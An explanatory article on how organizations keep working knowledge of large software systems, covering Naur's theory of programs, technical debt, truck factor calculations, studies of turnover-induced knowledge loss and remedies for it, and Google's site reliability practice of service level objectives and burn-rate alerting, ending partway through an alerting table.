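# How organizations keep working knowledge of software systems nobody fully understands

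## What an organization can know about its software

The software behind a bank, an online shop or a social network can run to millions of lines of code and stay in use for decades. Many of the people who wrote it have moved on by the time it needs changing. Nobody understands the whole system, yet the organization has to repair it when it breaks and change it when customers or regulators want something new. Programmers and researchers have argued since at least the 1980s about what kind of knowledge this takes and where that knowledge resides.

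The gaps include even basic facts about a company's own product. The engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Nobody knows how large software products work*, lists questions that often only a handful of employees can answer: whether a certain type of user has access to a certain feature, what happens when someone takes a certain action in a certain situation, and how many different plans the company sells. Sometimes nobody knows the answer. If a customer in the European Union runs the product on its own servers and asks whether it is entitled to some feature, an engineer may have to read the code or experiment with the product to find out.

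Part of the reason is that features interact. As Goedecke explains in *Wicked features*, engineers have to consider some features every time they build anything else. Letting users attach images in a to-do-list app is a manageable job on its own. But suppose the company also sells a version that customers install on their own machines, keeps customer data in several regions, splits it across many databases and offers the app in several languages. The engineers then have to decide where to store images when the usual cloud storage is unavailable, whether the images follow a customer who moves between regions, how to split the new table, and how long to allow for translating the new text. If they forget one of these, they find out from a complaint or an outage. Companies still build features that complicate later work because the customers who want them pay the most.

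Goedecke thinks documenting everything could work in theory but is very hard in practice, because people have to write faster than their colleagues change the system. Many of the system's behaviors were also never intended. They result from how several default choices happen to combine, so whoever documents them is discovering them for the first time.

The way companies divide the work explains the rest. Engineers split a system into components. Each component does a particular job, and other components use it through an agreed interface. A component's dependencies are the things it needs in order to work, such as other components, libraries of outside code or suppliers' services. A team then has to know only its own component and the interfaces of its dependencies. *The demon of the gaps*, a software engineer's post on the blog Surfing Complexity, describes this arrangement as mainly a way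 to let the organization grow, rather than the software.

Dividing knowledge of a system by component works until a fault involves several components at once. In the production system, the one real users depend on, every component may look healthy on its own while customers still get wrong results. Somebody then has to work out how the components fit together, because the company has spent years organizing its work so that nobody needs to know this.

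### Working knowledge and mechanistic understanding

Such a company needs working knowledge, which is whatever it must know to operate its system, repair it and change it safely. People hold some of this knowledge, and the rest is in documents, tests and tools. Mechanistic understanding is an account of how a system's internal parts produce its behavior. It overlaps a good deal with working knowledge, but an organization can have either without the other.

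Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 experienced developers, architects and managers for *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, and later surveyed 56 professionals to check the findings. One manager recalled employees who "could very easily debug systems that they knew very little about". These employees had at least the working knowledge needed for repair, but little mechanistic understanding. Tests can make up for some of this missing understanding, because a developer can change unfamiliar code and rerun the tests to see whether anything else broke. One interviewee called this an "automation of understanding", though a few others said it is not a recommended way to work.

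Another interviewee gave an example of the opposite case. Programmers can write a file system, the software that stores and retrieves files, so that it either waits for each operation to finish or carries on in the meantime. Anyone who reads the code carefully can see which it does and trace a file all the way to the disk, which gives them a fairly complete mechanistic understanding. But the reasons for the choice may not appear in the code, and an engineer who doesn't know them can't tell whether switching to the other design would speed things up or break something that another component relies on.

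Levy and Feitelson call this missing part "unboxable" comprehension, to distinguish it from black-box comprehension (knowing what a component does) and white-box comprehension (knowing how it does it). Nobody can reconstruct it from the code, so it has to come from a record of intent or a conversation with the original developer. Where the records are poor or out of date, it is lost when the developer leaves. One interviewee described parts of a program where people could still fix bugs although nobody understood the module's "philosophy" anymore.

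The interviewers asked people how they understand systems, and many volunteered that they would rather not. One said that things change so fast that deep study is pointless. Another preferred to learn on demand because fifty colleagues were changing other parts of the system. So some of the ignorance that Goedecke describes is deliberate, and much of it is sensible. An engineer who insisted on understanding everything first would never change anything. Eleven interviews with mostly senior people cannot show how common each habit is, but they suggest that experienced professionals regard partial understanding as normal in their work.

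### The theory of a program

*Programming as Theory Building*, by the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985), is an influential account of what is lost when developers leave. Naur argued that the main product of programming is a kind of insight that the programmers themselves possess, which he called the theory of the program. He thought the common view of programming as the production of programs and documents was misleading, because he considered these texts secondary.

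He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, people have a theory of something if they can do certain things well and can also explain what they do, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is. They can also see how best to add something new to the program.

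The argument depends mainly on how programmers fit something new into a program. To do this well, a programmer has to notice that the new demand resembles something the program already handles. Naur held that people can't reduce this sense of resemblance to rules, just as they can't write down criteria for recognizing a face or a tune. If he was right, no set of documents, however long, can contain the theory.

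His main case concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written a good compiler for a certain programming language. Group B wanted one for a slightly extended version of that language, on a different computer, and decided to start from A's work. B got the full program text with annotations, extensive written design discussion, and a contract for personal advice, and its members were highly motivated. B sent its plans for the extensions to A for review. In several major cases, A found that the plans made no use of facilities already built into the compiler and instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design. A's members saw this at once and could suggest simple solutions that fit the existing structure.

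B finished its compiler with that help. Other programmers in B's organization later took it over without guidance from A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that so many shapeless additions had been made around it that the structure no longer did any good.

Naur's second case is a system for monitoring industrial production that had about 200,000 lines of code at each site. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at individual sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders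 solved easily.

These are two anecdotes from an author with a case to make, and neither rules out that better documents would have done better. But the compiler story gives some reason to doubt that documents are enough, because the documentation discussed at length the facilities that group B overlooked, and group B did not see that the information applied.

Naur concluded from this that a program lives as long as a team that has its theory controls changes to it, and dies when that team dissolves. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, and its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive by working closely with those who already have the theory, much as a music student learns by playing under supervision. Naur wrote that reviving a dead program from its documentation alone is "strictly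 impossible", and that a new team will usually do better to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

Goedecke describes something close to this death at present-day companies, where managers often destroy a team's knowledge of its part of the system when they reorganize teams. But the recovery that Goedecke also describes fits the idea of death less well. Engineers who have never worked on the code get answers by reading it, trying things out in a test environment, or forcing certain checks to come out true and watching the effect. The work is slow, and they may have to repeat it after the next change. Still, they recover a good deal about how an abandoned program behaves, though it is harder to recover why anyone wanted it to behave that way.

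### How much a written record can carry

Some of Naur's admirers rejected his claim of strict impossibility. Miller's *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs* quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who agreed that programming is theory building but believed that better documentation could communicate everything needed to maintain and modify a program. He proposed literate programming as such documentation, in which the programmer writes the code and an essay explaining it as one text. Burke's *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) treats Naur and Knuth as founders of competing schools.

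Miller defends Naur using Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Someone could know every true statement about juggling and still drop the balls. Likewise, having the theory of a program means being able to do things such as change the program well, and no text is itself an ability. This is true, but it proves less than Miller wants, because people can gain abilities from texts, as students do when they learn to solve physics problems by working through a textbook. The useful question for an organization is how much of the ability a competent newcomer can build up from the records, and answering it takes evidence.

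A little evidence comes from outside software. *Assessing the usability and efficiency of design rationale* (1997) reports Karsenty's study of mechanical engineering designers who were reusing an earlier design. They found answers to 41% of their questions in documents that recorded the reasons for the original decisions. So records of intent do pass on reasons, which is more than Naur's argument would lead one to expect, though here they left more than half of the questions unanswered.

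The arrival of coding agents, AI programs that write and run code, has revived the dispute. Burke points out that a language model does not learn during a working session, so on Naur's view the human programmer has to carry the whole theory. In *Knowledge as Code*, Martin Monperrus (2026) starts from nearly the same fact and concludes the opposite. He argues that because agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in the code. That agents need this does not show that it is possible. Monperrus also makes a better argument, that code differs from other writing because a machine can check it.

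One of his illustrations is a simplified radiotherapy program that computes the dose a treatment machine delivers, using a figure measured on that machine. A test repeats the measurement and fails if the computed dose is off by 2% or more. The machine's output drifts over the years, and the failing test alerts somebody when it has drifted too far, whereas a sentence in a manual would become false without anyone being alerted.

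Monperrus also concedes that a computer cannot execute goals, values or the reasons behind a choice. Programmers therefore have to put these in comments, and running the program does not check whether a comment is still true. Nor does it check whether a change fits the design. Naur observed that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce correct behavior, though some fit the design and others wreck it, so group B's patches might have passed every test of the compiler's output.

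The objection therefore shows that "strictly impossible" is too strong. Written reasons and runnable checks can convey much of what a team knows to people who never met the team. They are poor at conveying the judgment about which recorded facts matter for the change at hand. Newcomers still seem to acquire that judgment mostly by working on the system, preferably next to someone who knows it.

### Technical debt

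How much newcomers can learn from code also depends on whether anyone has updated it to reflect what the team has learned. Ward Cunningham's idea of technical debt began with this problem. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) describes a program for managing investment portfolios. Its source code was about four megabytes, and each member of the small team knew all of it at least in general terms, which Cunningham credits to their habit of revising or rewriting the mature sections many times. He wrote that shipping first-time code is like going into debt, and that a little debt speeds up the work provided that a rewrite soon pays it back. Without the rewrites, the program becomes "unmasterable" and each programmer ends up knowing only a narrow part.

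Readers often took the debt metaphor as permission to write sloppy code now and tidy it later. Cunningham rejected that reading in a 2009 video, the text of which appears in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*. He said programmers should always write code that reflects their understanding as well as possible, even when that understanding is partial. In his account, the debt is the mismatch that builds up as they learn more without updating the program, and the interest is the time they lose to that mismatch. He warned that if a team only ever adds features, the program eventually contains no understanding at all.

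The term "technical debt" has since widened, and now usually means extra future work created by design or code choices that save effort in the short term. *Managing Technical Debt* notes that teams can take on such debt in many ways besides shipping first-time code, and not always for bad reasons. Technical debt is distinct from cognitive debt, which is the gap between what a team understands about its software and what it needs to understand to do its work.

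### The line of representation

Naur wrote mainly about people reading and changing programs. Operating one raises a different problem, because nobody can look at a running program directly. The STELLA report of 2017 emphasizes this. It came out of a workshop that SNAFUcatchers, a consortium of Etsy, IBM, IEX and Ohio State University, held in New York that March. About twenty people attended, and the companies' engineers presented incidents from their own systems. A winter storm named Stella kept many of them in town an extra night.

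The report's central picture is a horizontal line, with the code, servers, databases and networks below it and the people above it. The line consists of screens, keyboards and other interfaces. SNAFUcatchers call it the line of representation because people see and act on the system only through representations. For example, an engineer types a command, reads the text that appears in reply, and infers what the servers are doing.

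That inference needs a mental model, a person's internal picture of how the system works. The engineer uses it to interpret the screen and to predict what the next command will do. Such models are always incomplete and partly wrong, and they become outdated as colleagues change the system. The workshop's engineers were experts, yet a common reaction among them was "I didn't know that it worked this way", about systems they worked on every day. The representations can fail as well. In one of the workshop's incidents, engineers lost some of their monitoring tools because these depended on the same web-server software that was failing.

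SNAFUcatchers estimates that if engineers stopped their continuous work on internet services, many would stop working within days, most within weeks and all within a year. Naur's dead program could keep running until somebody wanted to change it, but a modern service that nobody understands is likely to break before then.

The report opens with what it calls Woods' theorem, after David Woods of Ohio State. As a system grows more complex, "the accuracy of any single agent's own model of that system decreases rapidly". This is a generalization from experience rather than a mathematical theorem, with no proof and no measure of complexity or accuracy. The reasoning is that a detailed model of a large system takes so long to build that colleagues change some of the parts in the meantime. An engineer can therefore keep an up-to-date model of a small part of the system, or have a hold on much more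 of it that is out of date in places.

Hiring cleverer engineers would therefore not solve the problem. According to SNAFUcatchers, each person has to continually keep their own model good enough to make sense of the system and influence it. This standard is lower than complete understanding, and people can meet it. In the incidents at the workshop, the engineers started with fragmentary models and revised them quickly as they searched for the fault.

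Engineers also have to understand how their colleagues understand the system, well enough to cooperate with them. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) cites the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey for the view that no individual needs to understand every aspect of a system, as long as the team as a whole understands enough to make changes. But knowledge spread over a team helps only if people can bring it together. Suppose payments fail because of a change to a database. One engineer knows how the payment code retries a failed request, and another knows that the database now rejects repeated requests. Together they could explain the failure, but neither has any reason to think that what the other knows is relevant.

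According to Surfing Complexity, responders in the hardest incidents have to piece together what each of them knows on the spot, and there is little guidance on how to prepare for this. Finding an answer can be much easier on ordinary days. Goedecke says that if a healthy team owns the code, you can ask the whole team a question and at least one engineer will know the answer offhand. You still need to know which team to ask.

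## Measuring who holds the knowledge and keeping it when people leave

Knowing which team to ask helps only as long as somebody on that team still knows the answer. People resign, retire and move to other projects, and a company that hasn't prepared may discover what they knew only when something breaks. Jabrayilzade, Tüzün and colleagues interviewed 12 engineers about such problems in *Bus Factor In Practice* (2022). Eight had worked on reviving software that nobody on the team understood anymore. One said it had taken up to six person-months to get a project back on track, and two said their teams had to rewrite parts of a system from scratch.

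### Finding the gaps

A company can look for gaps in its knowledge in four steps. It lists the components of its software and who is responsible for each, estimates who really knows each component, picks out those that at most one person knows, and decides which to deal with first.

What people list as part of the system can greatly change the result. Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs, includes thousands of short installation recipes from outside contributors. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) estimated how many people Homebrew could lose before it was in serious trouble. The estimate was 250 with the recipes and 2 without them. They also left out code that a project had copied from elsewhere, since its own developers don't maintain it.

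The list should also show who can repair each component, because that may not be the person who runs it. Matsudaira's *Bad Software Architecture is a People Problem* describes someone in operations who keeps restarting a service that leaks memory but doesn't understand the code well enough to fix the leak. A list of who runs each component would include a name for that service, though the company may have nobody who can repair it.

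A small team can usually say who knows what without any tool. Two of the engineers whom Jabrayilzade and colleagues interviewed put the limit at about six to eight people. On a large project, there may be no one who can say this for the whole system, so researchers have tried to estimate it from the version history, which records who changed which file and when.

Deciding what to deal with first takes information that the version history doesn't contain. The interviewed engineers wanted to know how critical and complex a component is, what documentation exists and how likely its expert is to leave. *Knowledge Islands* (Cury and Avelino, 2024) presents a tool that shows how few people know each folder and file, and also scores files by importance. The score adds up the expertise of everyone who has contributed to a file, on the theory that files with major modifications matter most. But a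 backup script that nobody has touched for years would score low, even if the company couldn't survive without it. It is probably better to start with the parts whose failure would do the most harm and, among those, with the ones whose only expert may leave soon.

### The truck factor

The truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project without enough knowledge to continue. The name comes from imagining them hit by a truck, and many engineers say "bus factor" instead. People worried about such losses before either name existed. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology attended a meeting where the main objection to using the programming language Python was its dependence on its creator, Guido van Rossum. Just afterward, the employee posted an invented news item to the Python mailing list announcing van Rossum's death.

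Avelino and colleagues turned the idea into a calculation that a program can run on a project's version history. The program first works out the authors of each file, by which they mean the people who could maintain it from now on. Every developer who has changed a file gets a score, the degree of authorship (DOA):

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number of changes everyone else has made. Because of the logarithm, the first few changes by other people lower the score more than later ones do. Creating a file raises the score about as much as making seven changes to it, since 1.098 divided by 0.164 is 6.7. The weights come from experiments that other researchers ran on other systems.

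The program then divides each developer's score by the highest score for that file. A developer counts as an author if the result is above 0.75 and the original score is at least 3.293.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe maintain an invoicing program with ten files. Ana created the file that handles customers and has changed it 5 times, Ben has changed it 10 times, and Chloe has changed it once. For Ana, AC is 11, so her score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.820 − 0.798 = 4.413. Ben's score is 3.293 + 1.640 − 0.625 = 4.308, slightly lower than Ana's even though he has made twice as many changes. Chloe's is 3.293 + 0.164 − 0.890 = 2.567. Dividing by Ana's score gives 1 for Ana, 0.98 for Ben and 0.58 for Chloe, so Ana and Ben are authors and Chloe isn't.

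Doing the same for the other nine files might give this result:

| Files | Authors |
|---|---|
| Tax, discounts, refunds, currencies, rounding | Ana |
| Customers, invoices | Ana and Ben |
| Reports | Ben |
| Email, backups | Chloe |

The program removes people one at a time, always taking whoever is an author of the most files, until fewer than half of the files have an author left. Ana goes first because she is an author of seven files. That leaves five of the ten files with an author, which is exactly half, so the program continues. Ben is an author of three files and Chloe of two, so Ben goes next. Only email and backups still have an author, so the program stops. It has removed two people, so the truck factor is 2.

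On a project this small, minor differences in how the truck factor is calculated can change the result. The version in *Knowledge Islands* stops as soon as the share of files with an author falls to half or less, so it would stop after removing Ana and give a truck factor of 1.

A truck factor of 2 also makes this project sound safer than it is. If Chloe alone left, nobody would know how the backups work, and eight of the ten files have only one author. The calculation treats every file as equally important, as some developers told Avelino and colleagues. In a large system, losing the only person who knows a critical component can do serious damage long before half of the files have lost their authors.

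Avelino and colleagues ran the program on 133 popular open-source projects on GitHub. The truck factor was 1 for 34% of the projects and 2 for another 31%. The highest was 57, for the Linux kernel, even though they had excluded its hardware drivers.

They then asked the developers whether the results were right, and got usable replies about 62 projects. When unclear answers were left out, developers of 84% of the projects agreed at least partly that the program had found the main authors. Only 53% agreed at least partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble. The method seems fairly good at identifying who wrote most of the code, but much weaker at predicting what happens without them. Most of those who disagreed said that somebody else could take over. The main author of one project, homebrew-cask, had already left, and a remaining developer said it was coping thanks to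 thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers the rules.

The 53% may be too low, because developers answered in public on their projects' own pages, where admitting a risk could put users off. Such a number can cause other problems inside a company. Engineers surveyed by Jabrayilzade and colleagues worried that those listed as key engineers would feel irreplaceable, that everyone else would feel undervalued, and that a comfortable number would give managers a false sense of security. Jabrayilzade and colleagues suggest that each team should decide whether to use such a tool.

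### Writing code and knowing it

The truck factor calculation assumes that people know the code they wrote and don't know code they didn't write. Neither assumption is safe.

The formula barely accounts for forgetting. If Ana creates a file in a single change and never opens it again, Ben has to change it 12 times before she stops counting as an author. Developers of nine projects disputed the list of main authors that Avelino and colleagues sent them, in six cases because other people had since taken over. A developer of the programming language Clojure said that when code is old enough, even its original author has to start afresh.

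It is hard to say how quickly people forget. Jabrayilzade and colleagues surveyed 269 engineers, and 76% believed that knowledge of code fades. The median estimate was that it halves in four months, though answers varied widely. At that rate, an engineer would retain less than 2% of their knowledge after two years, which is hard to believe of someone who designed the component. The formula also gives engineers full credit for code that an AI tool wrote and they barely read.

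People also learn code they didn't write, most obviously through code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the product. In *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023) measured how much difference this makes on five large projects, including Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, and the programming language Rust. They counted a file as at risk if at most one person still active on the project knew it. About 80% of files were at risk when they assumed that only people who had changed a file knew it, but the figure fell to 33% when they assumed that reviewers knew it too.

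Adding reviewers could only have lowered the figure, so the fall doesn't show that reviewers know the files. Anyone who approved a change counted as knowing every file in it, even if they had only glanced at it. Hajari and colleagues left out changes to 100 or more files, on the grounds that nobody fully takes those in, but 33% is probably still too low. The comparison does show that a manager who looks only at who wrote the code could conclude that most of a system depends on very few people's knowledge when several people have at least read it.

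Engineers in the *Bus Factor In Practice* survey ranked writing code as the most important way to create or pass on knowledge, followed by reviews, discussions of reported problems, and writing tests, with meetings lower. Jabrayilzade and colleagues therefore wrote a new formula that adds reviews and meetings and gives all contributions less credit as they age. They tried it on 13 projects at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, and compared the results with estimates from the projects' engineers.

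The new formula missed the engineers' estimates by 5.46 people on average, slightly less than the original's 5.80, but both errors are large. For eight projects the engineers had also named the key people, and in seven of those the two formulas gave the same people in the same order. Jabrayilzade and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing review data, so the trial provides little evidence on whether counting reviews helps. Only 14 engineers supplied estimates, and they often disagreed about the large projects.

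None of these formulas measures knowledge of what the software is for. Shafiq, Mayr-Dorn and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams*, tried to measure this from what people write about. They took about 300,000 problem reports and 1.3 million comments from 518 open-source projects, grouped the words into topics, and looked for "keepers", the core developers who hold most of the knowledge of a topic. When a keeper left abruptly, the team's familiarity with the topic tended to drop. Part of that drop follows from the method, because it measures familiarity by how much people write about a topic and the keeper has stopped writing. But the method can identify people the truck factor would miss, such as someone who answers everyone's questions and seldom changes the code.

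A company can use these figures to decide whom to talk to. If the version history shows one author for the payment code, a manager can ask that person who else could fix it, and then talk to the people they name. Being able to explain a past failure in that code, or make a small change to it without help, is better evidence that someone knows it than the number of changes they have made.

### What happens when people leave

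The software researcher Audris Mockus studied whether departures affected the defects that customers reported in a large software project at Avaya, a telecommunications company. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (Aranda, 2011) summarizes the results. Customers were more likely to report defects where people had recently left the organization. Arrivals didn't seem to have this effect, perhaps because newcomers start with simple tasks. Measures of organizational change accounted for over 20% of the variation in how fault-prone the code was, although its technical complexity mattered more.

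This correlation doesn't show that losing knowledge caused the defects. *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby, 2015) points out that Avaya was experimenting with outsourcing at the time and that layoffs were common. Layoffs take knowledge away, but they also leave fewer people to test the product. The same correlation could also appear if a company cuts staff first on products that are already in trouble, or if engineers quit because the code is bad.

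Interviews give better evidence of how the damage happens, though not of how much there is. In Robillard's *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, 27 developers and managers at three companies described their experiences, including cases in which the missing expert clearly slowed the repair. After an incomplete handover, one developer spent three or four long days just working out where a problem was. A manager whose team had to rebuild lost knowledge said they wasted much more time than they would have with the expert there from the start.

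The truck factor is calculated as if people leave suddenly, completely and for good. Robillard collected 41 situations in which a team lost knowledge, and many did not fit this pattern. Some developers had moved to another project in the same company, and when a colleague asked about a feature they had built ten years earlier, they no longer remembered it. Engineers on weekend duty received urgent problems in parts of the system they knew nothing about. At one company, a client cut the work from four full-time developers to eight hours a month, and the developers who stayed on forgot things they had never written down. A company that tracks only resignations will miss these losses.

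The size of a loss also varies widely. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (Wilson, 2021) reviews a study in which Peter Rigby and colleagues applied methods from financial risk analysis to an Avaya project and Google's Chrome browser. They measured how many files became abandoned each quarter, counting a file as abandoned once people who had left owned more than 90% of its lines. Past losses could be more than three times the expected loss, and simulations based on past departures produced losses more than five times the expected loss. A manager who plans for an average quarter could therefore be badly unprepared.

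Rigby and colleagues also simulated disasters in which developers leave without warning, and found that simple truck factor estimates exaggerate the potential loss. Separately, they found that most developers who took over abandoned files had at least a year of experience (81% at Avaya and 54% at Chrome). Those percentages leave out files that nobody took over. Jabrayilzade and colleagues cite Nassif and Robillard's *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* for the finding that abandoned files stay abandoned for a long time. Wilson also doubts that changes to files capture who knows what very accurately, but offers no better measure.

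In the most extreme case, a project loses everyone who knows it well. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, looked for such losses in 1,932 popular GitHub projects. They treated developers as gone if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. By that standard, 315 projects (16%) had lost all their key developers at least once. Of these, 128 (41%) recovered, usually because a single new person took charge.

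The developers of some of the other 187 projects may have left because the project was dying, so their departure didn't necessarily kill it. Jabrayilzade and colleagues make this point, suggesting that some projects may have reached the end of their useful life. Avelino and colleagues checked how the 187 projects described themselves and found only one that called itself complete, and its maintainers were still fixing bugs. So few of the projects had stopped because the work was done, but the check can't rule out that users had moved on to something better.

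The projects that recovered were younger when they lost their key developers, with a median age of three years, compared with four for the rest. They also had slightly fewer developers, so having many contributors did not in itself protect a project. More than half of the new maintainers who answered a survey by Avelino and colleagues had stepped in because they were using the software themselves. The difficulty they mentioned most often was lack of time, followed by trouble getting permission to change the main copy of the code.

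A company can easily fix the permission problem by making sure at least two people hold each password and access right. It can also pay someone to take over, which most open-source projects can't do, so the 41% figure is weak evidence of a company's chances.

### Keeping the knowledge

Companies can have more people review code, rotate engineers between components, or let a newcomer shadow an expert, which means working alongside them. They can keep decision records, which state what the team decided and why. When somebody leaves they can hold a handover, and afterwards they can call that person with questions. Each of these has a cost, and for each there are signs that it isn't working:

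| Remedy | Main cost | Sign that it isn't working |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading reviews | Slower and less expert reviews | New reviewers approve changes without comment, and the same few people handle anything difficult |
| Rotation | Lower output while people learn | Questions still go to the previous owner |
| Shadowing | Two people's time on one job | The newcomer can't finish a task when the expert is away |
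| Decision records | Time to write and update them | People ask a colleague where the document is, or whether it is still true |
| Exit handover | The leaver's last weeks and the successor's time | The successor pieces together answers from old problem reports |
| Calling former staff | Very little | Replies take weeks, or the person no longer remembers |

Spreading reviews has the most evidence behind it, although the evidence comes from a simulation. Hajari and colleagues took more than 80,000 past reviews from their five projects, replaced one reviewer in each with somebody chosen by a rule, and recalculated who would have known what. Choosing people who had often changed the files increased the reviewers' expertise, but it raised the number of files at risk by 26% because the same people kept seeing the same code. Choosing whoever had the most to learn raised the number by 72% because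 reviews went to occasional contributors, who were less likely to stay on the project.

The best compromise was a rule that took into account how many people already knew the files. If a change included any file that two or fewer people knew, the rule chose a reviewer who would learn from the review and was likely to stay. Otherwise it chose an expert with few reviews waiting. In the simulation, this reduced the number of files at risk by 28% and made reviews slightly more expert overall. It also spread the work more evenly, which matters because the busiest fifth of reviewers were doing at least three quarters of the reviewing. But the simulation assumes that people learn every file they review. If busy engineers just click "approve", the number of files counted as at risk will fall even though the engineers have learned nothing.

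The studies' only evidence for rotation is opinion. Several of the engineers Jabrayilzade and colleagues interviewed recommended it. But a rotation is also an internal transfer, and Robillard's interviewees described former owners who forgot their old component or were too busy to answer questions about it. A company that rotates people too quickly could end up with several engineers who half remember a component and nobody who can repair it. It is safer to move one person at a time and leave the previous owner some regular work on the component.

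Shadowing comes closest to Naur's advice that newcomers should learn by working with people who already know the program. Robillard's interviews suggest why an explanation alone isn't enough. One manager said that people think they understand everything in a handover session until a customer reports a problem. Another had taken notes on a program without ever having run it, and later had to work out what the notes meant. So the newcomer should do the work while the expert watches, at least some of the time. This takes a lot of staff time. One software architect described sending three or four colleagues to the experts for two weeks only to build the relationship, before they could learn anything else from them. None of these studies measured how much shadowing helps.

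In Avelino and colleagues' truck factor survey, developers most often named documentation as something that would soften the loss of a main author (36 answers), followed by an active community (15). But Robillard's interviewees had mostly run into obstacles when using documents and recordings. Some documents were out of date, and one developer sometimes could not find the right one without help from the expert it was meant to replace. Some recordings were in an old format that nobody was sure how to play. In one case, someone who left had deleted everything, including the recordings of the handover.

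*Learning From Software Failures* (2025) describes a similar problem at a national space research center. Six of the ten participants said that people frequently joined and left teams and took their knowledge of past failures with them. Engineers had too little time to write down what they had learned, and the notes they did write were scattered across several platforms, which writing more would not have solved. A successor is more likely to read a short record, kept in one agreed place, that gives the reasons they can't recover from the code.

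Handovers fail mainly for lack of time. One developer in Robillard's study had a colleague who built a new feature alone and then left on two weeks' notice, and nobody had planned for anyone else to learn it. Recordings of handover sessions tended to be too general, and people got fed up with searching an hour of video for one answer. An executive at another company had more success by asking a departing developer to pick out the past changes that contained all the relevant code, so that they could go through them together. Those changes then served as a model for later work.

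The company also has to choose the right successor. Rigby and colleagues estimated that having successors in place could reduce the expected loss by as much as 15%. They predicted successors from the version history correctly 34% to 48% of the time, so the history is useful for drawing up a shortlist. The team can then say who on it is willing and has the time.

Calling former staff takes almost no effort and occasionally works very well. One retired developer left contact details and used the free time to write down what the people supporting the product ought to know. Others had left no way to reach them, and some developers in Robillard's study were reluctant to bother a former colleague unless they had no choice. A company can ask people who leave whether they would take the occasional call, but it shouldn't rely on them to answer.

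An expert's vacation is a low-risk time to test any of these remedies, because the expert will be back. Nine of the 12 engineers Jabrayilzade and colleagues interviewed had worked on projects where a crucial part depended on so few people that work could stall when they were sick or away. A manager can list the requests that wait for someone's return and give those tasks to a second person before the next vacation. At one company Robillard studied, staff who covered for absent colleagues kept receiving undocumented requests they had never seen before. The team's support documentation began when one member wrote down how to handle the requests that usually came to that person.

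## Running a service by its measured behavior

An engineer who answers an alert at night may be looking at a component they have never worked on. Spreading knowledge through a team makes this less likely, but can't rule it out in a system that nobody fully understands. Site reliability engineering, which Google developed more than 20 years ago and still uses for services such as Search and Gmail, reduces how much the engineer needs to know. The company decides in advance how well the service must work for its users, measures whether it does, and acts when it doesn't. Engineers can often restore a service this way before anyone knows what went wrong.

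### Choosing an indicator and an objective

The method starts with a service level indicator, which measures one aspect of how well the service works. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends dividing the number of good events by the total number of events. For an online shop, the indicator might be the share of requests that succeed, or the share of home page loads that finish within a tenth of a second.

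The result depends on where the company measures. A server's log leaves out requests that never reach the server. A program that loads the page from outside will detect those failures, but it may miss a fault that affects only some users. Code inside the page gives the closest measure of what users experience, but the company then has to run another service to collect the results. Google suggests starting with whatever takes the least work, such as existing logs, and improving the measurements later.

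The company then sets a service level objective, a numerical target for the indicator over a stated period, such as 99.9% of requests over 30 days. A target of 100% would be a mistake. Google's *Embracing Risk* points out that people on a 99% reliable smartphone can't tell whether the service behind it is 99.99% or 99.999% reliable, yet each improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before. To meet a 100% target, the company would also have to stop changing the service, because changes are the most common cause of outages.

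An objective is useful only if people agree to act on it. Product managers have to agree that anything worse would be unacceptable to users. Developers have to agree to make the service safer if it misses the objective, and the engineers who run it have to agree that they can meet the objective without wearing themselves out. Before they discuss the objective, each group may have its own idea of how reliable the service needs to be.

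If a service does much better than its objective, other teams start to rely on the better performance. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example of Chubby, an internal service that failed so rarely that Google began taking it offline on purpose. A planned outage shows which systems can't cope without the service, at a time when engineers are ready to restore it.

### Spending the error budget

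The error budget is the amount of failure that the objective allows. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so an objective of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of total outage. If the service receives 100 million requests in that time, 100,000 of them may fail. Counting minutes and counting requests can give different results, because a ten-minute outage at the busiest time of day affects far more requests than one at night. Google usually counts requests, because its services run in so many places that some part of each is nearly always working.

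Engineers need to know when a fault is using up the error budget too fast. They can measure this with the burn rate, which is the current failure rate divided by the rate that would use up the budget exactly at the end of the period. For a 99.9% objective, a burn rate of 1 means that 0.1% of requests are failing, and a burn rate of 14.4 means that 1.44% are. Alerting on the burn rate is better than alerting whenever more than 0.1% of requests fail over ten minutes, which Google's *Alerting on SLOs* calculates could produce 144 alerts a day from a service that still met its objective.

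There are 720 hours in 30 days. An hour at a burn rate of 14.4 therefore uses 14.4 ÷ 720 = 2% of the month's budget, and the whole budget would last 50 hours. Google suggests these thresholds as a starting point:

| Share of budget used | Period | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Alert the engineer on duty at once |
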